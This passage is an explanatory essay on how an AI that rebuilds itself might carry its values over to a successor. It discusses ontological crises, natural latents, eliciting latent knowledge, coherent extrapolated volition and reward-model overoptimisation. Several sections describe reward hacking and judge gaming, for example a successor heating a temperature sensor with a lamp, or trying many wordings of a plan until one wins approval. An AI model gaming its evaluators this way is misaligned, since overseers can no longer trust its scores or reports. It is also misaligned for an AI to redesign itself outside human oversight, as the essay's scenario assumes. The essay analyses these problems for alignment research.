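Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks omissions are usually disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that the future would contain almost nothing worthwhile unless whatever shapes it inherits human values reliably and in detail. His best-known example is boredom. An alien mind that shared almost all our values but not our wish for variety might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

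He was writing about human values, but the argument would apply to any mind whose values combine more by multiplication than by addition. The argument also depends on the successor being powerful enough to fill the world with whatever it likes best. A rebuilt superintelligence would have that power, so leaving out a value that had no visible effect on the old network's everyday choices might make an enormous difference later.

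Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts this. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that people also differ from one another in their values, perhaps even after unlimited reflection. Human values are therefore a region rather than a single point, and a future run by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse than one run by some other human. She also observes that machine learning handles other complicated things well. A human face is hard to describe in rules, but image generators draw convincing faces without omitting features such as the nose.

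The comparison with faces is a good reason to doubt that a learned copy of some values would be missing a major part. It is weaker for a written specification, because the image generators succeeded by storing what they learned about faces in their weights. It also concerns typical faces, while a powerful successor would search for the best outcome it could find. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that image-recognition networks would label with high confidence. They found some that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that the networks classified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. The same networks recognised ordinary photographs well, and their errors became serious on images found by searching for the highest score.

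Some supporters of shard theory object to the search itself. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a post by Alex Turner and Garrett Baker in the series by Pope and colleagues, argues that an agent built to find the plan with the highest score will look for plans that fool the scoring, and that no scoring rule is likely to withstand this. A person who cares about a friend thinks of a few things to do, and their other concerns rule out the strange ones. They don't search every possible plan for the one that looks most friendly. If an AI's values work like this, small gaps in the values may do little harm while the values stay in the network.

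Converting such values into a utility function for a successor to maximise could then create the fragility Yudkowsky describes. The AI could avoid that by also specifying how the old network used its values, including how widely it searched and when it stopped. But those habits may partly reflect the old network's limited ability, which the rebuild is meant to improve. A successor that considers a billion plans where the old network considered ten will find strange ones the old network never had to judge.

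## What happens to values when the new system describes the world in different terms?

A specification can cover all of an AI's values in the right proportions and still use terms that mean nothing to the AI's successor. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep some region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its description of the world at all. It now has an ontological crisis and can't make plans until it works out what its old goal means in the new terms.

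A rebuild could cause the same trouble without any new physics. The old network might track "cold" as a single quantity that mixes cold rooms with cold weather, as in the wood-stove example, while a readable program would probably store the two separately. *Ontology identification*, an article about AI goals and changing world models, says an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent a thing long before it discovers that the thing consists of something else.

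### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the state. The agent never observes the state directly. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. The old model consists of T₀ and A₀, and the new one of T₁ and A₁.

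The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. This may look backwards, but the agent has utilities only for old states, so to judge a new state it has to ask which old state that corresponds to. The answer can be a set of probabilities. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then the old utility function U:

new utility of state s = Σ φ(old state | s) · U(old state)

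If a new state corresponds with equal probability to an old state worth 0 and another worth 10, it is worth 5.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever labels their states have. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ should match them state for state, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To find such a map, he has each model predict the other. Starting from a new state, the agent converts it to an old one with φ, works out the effect of an action in the old model, and converts the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹, which doesn't have to be an exact inverse. It then compares the result with what the new model predicts directly. It does the same in the other direction, and also checks that the two models predict similar signals. The best pair of maps has the smallest total error:

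Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when the two are the same. De Blanc's program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total.

### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

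Most people would say that it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than expected. He ran his program ten times, and the best map it found gives these results:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
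| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map preserves the original goal and also works for some more complicated ones. For example, if the old cells were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that the agent wanted to be as far right as possible, the new cells are worth 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4.

The last column applies de Blanc's matrix to a goal he didn't test, standing in the third of four cells. That cell is both third from the left and second from the right, but in the longer corridor these are different cells. The translated goal sends the agent to cell 4, the second from the right. If the agent had valued the old cell for being two steps from a door at the left end, it should stand in new cell 3 instead, but the translated goal gives cell 3 only about half the value of cell 4.

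De Blanc's method can't take the agent's reasons into account, because it calculates φ only from the structure of the models. Every agent with these two models gets the same φ, even if the agents want different things. The old utility function doesn't include the reasons either, since it only assigns a value of 1 to cell 3 and 0 to the others. An AI would have to know why it valued cell 3, and a specification that listed only utilities would leave that out.

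Even with the best map, the two models partly disagree. If the agent steps right from the middle of the five cells, the new model predicts that it will reach cell 4. The route through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only about 36% and cell 5 about 50%, because half the time φ treats the middle cell as if it were next to the end.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It applies only to finite models, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and possible actions, which a system with a completely new design might not do.

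### When concepts split, merge or disappear

Even a goal that is simpler and more precise than human values may be hard to translate. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) proposed the test case of an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Atoms count for as long as they stay bonded this way. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how to specify a program that would pursue this goal, even if the AI had unlimited computing power.

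One difficulty is that an old concept can split. Imagine that the AI learned about carbon before anyone knew about neutrons, and later discovers that some carbon atoms, carbon-14, have two more neutrons than the ordinary kind. These atoms form the same bonds but are heavier. Yudkowsky's definition includes them because he wrote it with neutrons in mind, but the AI's original goal doesn't specify whether they count. *Ontology identification* compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees. Once people think of a person as a brain with certain parts and abilities, they can see that chimpanzees have some of these and lack others. Rewriting "person" in terms of brain parts therefore settles a moral question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

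Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of someone who values "heat", including both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers, and then learns that the two have nothing physical in common. The person could keep valuing both, or could decide that they never really cared about one of them.

Old concepts can also merge. Suppose an AI wants to protect the evening star and doesn't care about the morning star. If it learns that both are Venus, a single object replaces one it cared about and one it didn't. De Blanc's reverse map, φ⁻¹, shows how a mechanical translation might handle this. If an agent goes from five cells to four and its goal was the middle cell, old cell 2 gets a value of 0.270 and old cell 3 gets 0.283, so an agent that maximises utility will always choose cell 3.

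That small difference is arbitrary, because the corridor looks the same in a mirror. Swapping left and right throughout gives another pair of maps with exactly the same total error, and with those maps the agent would always choose cell 2. The search program's random starting point determines which pair it finds, and so could determine how the agent behaves for the rest of its existence.

Finally, a concept may have no counterpart. Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. An AI that had come to value caloric could give up that value or look for the closest real thing, such as electricity. Arbital adds the option of going back to the feeling about warmth that made caloric seem valuable and attaching it to the movement of particles. To do that, the AI would need to know which of its values came first and which it derived from a mistaken theory. *Ontology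 Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives a starker example, in which an agent must find someone's sister when that person has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems of very different difficulty, and that each needs its own methods.

A translation can also fail to find a counterpart that exists. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines that programmers teach a system to produce diamond using a model in which atoms are basic objects. The system later adopts a nuclear model that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. A person would look for nuclei with six protons, but the system might find no carbon at all. It would not necessarily shut down. Say it gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9999%, and every action produces zero diamond in that model. The expected utility of an action a is then

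EU(a) = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (diamond from a if atoms are basic)

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects which action the system chooses. The system would put all its effort into a possibility it considers one in a million.

Arbital recommends that if something valuable turns out to consist of other things, an agent should by default value those things in the same way. Someone who loves warmth and learns that it is the disordered motion of particles would still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. This seems sensible and would handle most ordinary concepts, but Arbital notes that consistency doesn't require it. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that cared about moving particles, and neither would want to become the other. An AI that has only the old value and the new physics needs some further preference to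 decide whether to carry the value over, as it did when it had to repair a cycle.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem about planners and rewards, sees these cases as points on a scale. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), his example of an easy case is a car in a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car. He says it really isn't clear what to do about extreme changes of ontology, which are at the other end of the scale.

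### Could an AI keep its old ontology?

An agent that never changes its ontology avoids ontological crises because its goal and all its theories use the same basic terms, so its utility function always applies. It is therefore fair to object that translation isn't inevitable, since the AI could rebuild everything else and keep its old way of describing the world.

*Ontology identification* describes a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. The variant is designed to make diamonds, and it can only consider explanations in which the universe is made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that the world is quantum. The simplest explanation left is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what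 the agent sees. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer, and we can't predict what it would do in the real one.

The agent is still maximising the same utility function, so by its own standards nothing has gone wrong. But a successor like this would be no use to an AI that wanted the diamonds around it. A less extreme version would predict the world badly, which defeats much of the purpose of rebuilding.

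The goal could also refer only to the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this option because the inputs only stand for the change in the world that a designer wants, and the agent could manipulate them, like the heating controller that warms its own sensor. A successor with different sensors would still face the translation problem.

A more promising compromise is to keep the old concepts at one level and change the levels below. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when choosing an alloy, and a new theory of the atom doesn't change the concept of a wing. Similarly, an AI that values warm rooms may never need to restate "warm room" in terms of quantum fields, as long as its model connects the two levels correctly. Soares suspects that progress on ontology identification will require a better understanding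 of such multi-level models. According to *ontology identification*, nobody had yet proposed a formal way to reason about probability with them, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

### Concepts that carry over

Some concepts may survive a change of ontology without any special effort. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this is certain to happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between those parts with hidden quantities, called latents, and the two agents may use completely different ones. Alice wants to know whether Bob's latents are bound to determine the value of hers. They are if her latent meets two conditions:

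1. Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
2. Redundancy: it is possible to work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural". Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Either of two small regions some distance apart is enough to measure the temperature very precisely, which gives redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one region gives practically no information about their motion in the other, which gives mediation.

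The theorem requires Bob's latents to meet the first condition too, so they must account for everything the two regions have in common, including the temperature. His latents must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if he has never heard of it and doesn't believe in atoms. This is encouraging for the agent that wanted to control the temperature and then switched to a model of the world without atoms.

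Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it must therefore be determined by X₁ alone and, by the same argument, by X₂ alone. Without further assumptions about Bob, only natural latents are guaranteed to be functions of his latent.

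The theorem applies only when natural latents exist, which they don't always, and when the agents agree in their predictions about the two parts of the world. A superintelligence that changes its ontology to predict better will sometimes disagree with its old model. For example, the corridor agent's old model predicts three steps from end to end, and its new one predicts four. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that Bob's latents determine Alice's, and doesn't provide the formula. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to find out which of their words refer to natural latents.

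In practice most natural latents are approximate, and the theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with the same coin. The two medians nearly always agree. Someone who has seen only the second set of flips has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. This implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

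The error is small overall but very unevenly spread. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about three percentage points of one half. For the most evenly balanced of these, the median is close to a toss-up. If a value depended on the median, its translation would be reliable for nearly every coin but almost worthless for the few balanced ones. Disputes about carbon-14 or chimpanzees also concern cases at the edge of a concept, and a successor that considers a very large number of plans will reach many such cases.

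It is also unclear how many of an AI's values concern natural latents. A bicycle's colour meets the redundancy condition, because any small patch of a photograph of its frame reveals the colour. But it may fail the mediation condition, because two patches can also share the same lighting. Pain that a person successfully hides leaves few traces, and two models could agree about everything anyone observes and still describe the pain differently.

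### An ontology that nobody has read

De Blanc's method starts with two complete tables of states, and Soares's programmers could find the atoms by inspecting the system's first world model. A neural network has no explicit list of states or objects to inspect. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes not knowing what the world is made of from not knowing how a system represents it. An AI that was once an ordinary neural network has the second problem with its own old ontology. Before it can restate "warm room" in new terms, it has to find out what its old network classified as a warm room.

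Some researchers have tried to identify the categories that language models use. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found stable categories in the early language models BERT and ELMo. Some, such as whether a name belongs to a person, matched human categories, while others, such as a distinction between large and small numbers, did not appear in the usual lists. *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (2025) mapped a language model's idea of musical genres. The genres' positions on the map were broadly consistent but shifted with the wording of the request. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the categories implied by ChatGPT's answers, such as living organisms and inanimate objects, but cautioned that a language model doesn't, strictly speaking, use an ontology in either of the senses the paper considers.

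It may be possible to translate an ontology without knowing what its terms mean. A text embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a network uses to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but two networks usually give the same text completely different lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a program that learns to convert one network's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

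Jha and colleagues trained the program on embeddings of a million passages from each network, with no passage in both sets. The program converts both networks' embeddings into a shared space, and from there into either network's own space. Training requires converted embeddings to be statistically indistinguishable from real ones, texts that were close together to stay close, and an embedding converted to the other network's space and back to return to where it started. The translation failed when they dropped any one of the requirements they tested.

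They then translated a text's embedding into the other network's space and looked for the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings there. When the two networks came from different base models, the nearest one belonged to the same text between 82% and 100% of the time, compared with 1 in 8,192 by chance. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) has since attempted the same task with linear transformations, which are much simpler maps.

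The results were less consistent on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues trained the program on questions and Wikipedia text, and also tested it on tweets and medical records. For translations from a network called E5 to one called GTR, the success rate was 82% on the familiar material and 80% on tweets, though with only 800 tweets to choose from. On medical records it was 1%. The average similarity between the translated embeddings and the correct ones fell only from 0.74 to 0.66, so someone who checked only similarity might have missed the drop in the success rate. Other pairs did much better on the medical records, and two networks that shared a base model reached 100%. With CLIP, a network trained partly on images, the rate ranged from 0% to 72%.

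Jha and colleagues take their results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that large networks converge on the same internal representation because they all model the same world. Wentworth and Lorell list other evidence for convergence, including that parts of different networks can be merged successfully and that babies learn a new word from a few examples.

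Networks that do modular addition give mixed evidence about whether different networks learn the same methods. A transformer and an image generator learned the same trigonometric method, but other small networks learned different ones. If networks can learn such different methods for addition, they can presumably also learn different representations of what makes a person comfortable. The text networks that Jha and colleagues tested were also similar to begin with, since all were transformers trained to represent the meaning of text.

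The strong hypothesis covers only networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. A readable program designed by a superintelligence would have no training objective in this sense, and its designer would choose its concepts for efficiency. Convergence between networks is therefore encouraging mainly for an AI that moves from one network to another. To expect shared concepts after a conversion to code, we would need a reason why good world models of every kind share them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem provides such a reason for natural latents.

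Even a good translation of meanings could lose the values. A map that places 99% of texts correctly matches regions of one space to regions of another. The specification also has to draw boundaries within a region, for instance between a family that is comfortable and one that has stopped complaining, and the 1% of texts that the map misplaces could be the ones near that boundary.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

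A translator could also learn the wrong thing and pass every test. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to describe how. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the video would see a diamond, but the predictor may well represent the theft internally, since this helps it forecast the video.

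The owners want a second program, the reporter, that looks at the predictor's internal activity and answers "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on cases in which they know the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would answer every training case correctly. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports on it. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two disagree only when the person is wrong, and the training data contains no such cases because people provided the labels.

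The difference between ontologies makes the wrong reporter more likely. Direct translation would be easy to learn if the predictor's model contained an object labelled "diamond". But the predictor may represent the vault in terms that no person uses, and the translation could then be long and complicated. The human simulator needs only a model of how people interpret videos, which the predictor might already contain. A preference for simple reporters, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, could therefore favour the simulator. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* similarly worries that a strict simplicity requirement could rule out the direct translator, because the translator may have to work from a very large and sophisticated predictor.

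In a rebuild, the old network takes the place of the human and the new system takes the place of the predictor. Suppose the old network valued a warm bedroom, and the AI trains a translator on 10,000 situations that the old network has judged. In a situation outside the training set, a lamp is heating the temperature sensor in a freezing bedroom. The new system's model includes the lamp. A direct translator would report a cold bedroom, while a simulator of the old network would report a warm one, because the old network would have judged it warm. A successor that used the simulator would have a reason to heat the sensor with a lamp, even if the bedroom stayed cold.

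The comments on *implications of automated ontology identification* also discuss where a successful translator would get its information. Suppose it learned a concept from a limited set of plain factual questions and then applied it correctly everywhere. If applying the concept correctly requires understanding people's values, and the questions contained nothing about values, it is hard to see where that understanding came from. One commenter's first reaction was that it came from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find. That seems right, but there was no such boundary for the corridor agent, since its old goal did not distinguish between the third cell from the left and the second cell from the right. Christiano and his co-authors avoided the hardest of these cases by asking only for answers to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, but they still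 found no method they expected to work in the worst case.

Later experiments have tested an easier version of this problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and others trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever a question contained the name "Bob". Simple linear formulas applied to the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer. This shows that a network can represent a truth it doesn't output, and that researchers can sometimes extract it. But the researchers already knew the right answers, and the models represented those answers in the same terms as the researchers did, so the experiment involved little difference in ontology.

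An AI translating its own values has some advantages over the owners of the vault. It can run both the old network and the new system as often as it likes, and it can stage deceptions like the lamp. If it then shows the old network the whole room, the network can correct its verdict, and training on the corrected cases will penalize the simulator. This works for deceptions that the old network can recognize once it is shown them. The new system may also represent things that can't be described in any way the old network could interpret, and the AI would have no corrected verdicts to train on there.

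## Could the specification point to the old network instead?

An AI could avoid much of this work by giving its successor the short written goal "Do what the old network would approve." This refers to the old values without describing them, much as someone can leave a house to "my eldest grandchild" before any grandchild is born. Agent-5's single goal in *AI 2027* similarly refers to whatever Agent-4 eventually decides it wants.

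The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of an AI whose values refer to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Most writing on the subject is about human values, but a specification can refer to the old network's values in the same way.

"Would approve" could mean several things. The successor might keep an exact copy of the old network and ask it. It might predict what the old network would conclude after long reflection. Or it might use the old network, or part of it, to judge outcomes inside an otherwise new design.

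### Why point instead of describe?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues against giving an AI a short list of moral principles. He imagines human values as a sum of components, U₁, U₂ and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Even if ten principles roughly captured the first ten components, the AI would ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. A specification that points to the old network can't omit a drive in this way, because it refers to the whole network.

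Pointing to the old network also avoids most of the presupposition argument, because the AI has no written description of its values to check against the network.

The network itself is easy to preserve. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to keep detailed values intact for millions of years. They point out that writing records too little. Nobody can find out, for example, what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that later technologies created. An institution that had stored a whole mind could ask it about such dilemmas. Their subject is long-lived institutions, but the same method would suit an AI that is rebuilding itself.

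Storage errors are a minor problem. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies in different places protects against fires and earthquakes.

### Consulting a preserved copy

A stored mind that keeps working and learning may change its values, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy for each important or unfamiliar question. The institution would tell this copy only what it needs to judge the case. Since the way the copy learns these facts might influence its verdict, the institution could start several copies, inform them in different ways, and have them discuss the answer. Other AIs would handle routine decisions, aiming to do what this slower process would recommend.

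For a rebuilt superintelligence, the hard part is describing each plan in terms the copy of the old network understands, which brings back the problem of translating between ontologies. The wording also matters, since the rate at which today's language models trade one outcome for another can change by a factor of more than two when the task changes.

Suppose the old network would reject a certain plan under 99% of possible descriptions. If the successor tries 500 descriptions, and each has an independent 1% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 99.3%. Searching for plans and descriptions that win approval is enough to produce this result, even if the successor doesn't intend to deceive.

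One remedy is to have a separate system with no stake in the answer write the descriptions. That would probably help a great deal, but the rules for writing descriptions would then become part of the specification, and the old network's verdicts would depend on them.

Finnveden and colleagues expect some hard cases even with careful procedures. Well-informed copies may endorse something that less informed copies strongly reject, or copies with different experiences may never agree. A cautious institution could avoid the kinds of information that cause these disagreements, and in the extreme case stop doing philosophy. That might suit an institution whose main purpose is stability, but it is less attractive to an AI that is rebuilding itself partly to think better.

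### Predicting what it would conclude

Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known attempt to define approval by reflection. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew, which is box B. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that a powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together".

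In a harder case than the boxes, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he really hates Steve, that he thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on reading Fred's motives directly. An AI that extrapolated its old network in the same way would have to read the network's drives after all, unless it ran the network and let the network do the reflecting.

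Yudkowsky gives names to three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- *Spread* means that the result is unpredictable. The adviser whose preferences for honesty, kindness and obedience form a cycle has this problem if it could end up with any of the three rankings.
- *Muddle* means that the person contradicts themselves, for example by not wanting a banana if they get one and complaining if they don't.
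- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

He thinks that distant and uncertain conclusions should count for more as vetoes than as instructions. If our far-future selves would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, we have good reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes but little reason to fill our lives with them. A successor that treated the old network's predicted conclusions the same way would do less damage when a prediction was wrong.

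But someone still has to define the extrapolation. Yudkowsky points out that someone could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. The initial procedure has to be well defined and good enough to answer very complex questions, including how to improve the procedure itself. He hopes that a merely satisfactory initial definition would lead to a better one, but allows that different starting points might lead to different final definitions, each acceptable by its own standards.

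An AI would face the same choice. It could run its old network for a thousand simulated years, but it would have to decide what the network reads, whether the network talks to other copies, whether its weights may change, and when it has finished. If these choices affect the outcome, making them is part of choosing the values. The AI could ask the old network to make them, but the network's answer might again depend on how the AI asks.

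Yudkowsky declared his essay obsolete two days after finishing it, because he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a good place to live. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two lasting problems: the procedure would be extremely hard to build, and human values may not converge. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, still prefers the procedure to programming in a particular moral theory, which would have serious problems of its own.

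Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to state such a goal precisely. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the basic idea as a utility function:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

This looks like the kind of utility function Omohundro wanted, but almost all of its content is in the words on the right-hand side, and we don't know what they mean. Even if we did, Arbital adds, an AI would need more than U to make a decision. It would also need a definition of what it means to suppose that the AI takes a particular action, and Arbital suggests delegating that question to the AI too.

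Christiano thought his version was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. So a goal that refers to reflection can probably be made mathematically exact, but its definition of reflection may still be wrong.

### Keeping the old network as a component

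In a 2004 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's collective volition would be the same function that makes decisions about the AI's own code, rather than something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy. An AI could build its successor in a similar way, with new parts for perception, planning and memory, and the old network's judgement as the function that makes decisions.

To use the old network's judgement, the specification has to identify which part of the network produces it. The CoinRun agent's critic gave the wall a high value while its actor kept running past it, so the critic would have been the wrong part to keep, even though it looked like the judge. The old network may also have no separate part for judgement. Finnveden and colleagues hope that designers can separate an AI's goals cleanly from the rest of its thinking, but note that people seem to store their values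 in a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If the old network does too, extracting one part would leave some of its values behind.

Even a well-defined piece of the old network would need that network's internal signals as input, which a readable planner doesn't produce. To supply them, the AI would have to learn what they represent, which is much of the self-reading it was hoping to avoid.

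Keeping the whole network avoids having to extract part of it. But the successor must then present each plan to the network as an ordinary input, which brings back the problems of wording and translation.

### What happens when a planner optimises for a judge's score

Under any of these arrangements, a powerful planner looks for whatever a fixed network scores highly. Researchers have tested a small-scale version of this for several years, because companies train chatbots in much the same way. A second network, called a reward model or judge, learns from examples which answers people prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly.

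In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far for a learned judge's score. Collecting enough human opinions would have been expensive, so they used a judge model with 6 billion parameters (weights) in place of humans and treated its "gold" score as true quality. The gold judge compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model for a small judge's score and used the gold judge to score the results.

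They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small judge picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights so that it writes answers the small judge scores highly. In both cases the small judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

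reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write, calculated as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both coefficients have different values for the two methods.

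For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The values α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are only an illustration, give:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.8 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing from 24 million answers is no better than choosing from six, even though the top answer from the larger set would get a much higher score from the small judge.

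Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the judge learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, the judge may learn to reward length itself, even in answers that are far too long. The paper also considers a theoretical case in which training is split into k rounds, with a new judge for each, and calculates that this would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k. Ten rounds would add 2.3βd, and doubling that gain would take a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

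How this applies to a rebuilt AI depends on what the successor consults. If running the old network on every plan is too slow, the successor will probably train a faster imitation. The imitation then corresponds to the small judge and the old network to the gold judge, so the curves apply fairly directly.

An exact copy of the old network removes that gap, since it is the gold judge. But its quick verdict on a strange plan may differ from the one it would give if it fully understood the plan. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between the labels people give and what they actually intend. Their experiment doesn't measure that gap or cover models clever enough to manipulate the judge deliberately.

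The researchers could also see where the peak was because they had the gold judge. An AI with only the old network's quick verdict would see a score that kept improving. To find out when to stop, it would have to let the network examine some of the winning plans at length.

### Do better judges help?

Larger judges help. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the small judge grows. If a larger judge halved β and left α unchanged, the best-of-n peak would be twice as high and occur at twice the distance. The size of the model under training mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study using a different training method, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model. These results are mildly reassuring about powerful planners, but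 all these models are tiny compared with a superintelligence.

More data also helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality an optimiser can gain from M comparisons. With K for the allowed divergence from the original model, the gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

If the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising that number to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. An AI can get far more verdicts from its old network than a company can buy from people, but the extra verdicts would soon add very little.

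Size alone doesn't make a network a reliable judge. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight judges with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit a judge's weaknesses. On average they preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time, but every judge had at least one weak spot, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

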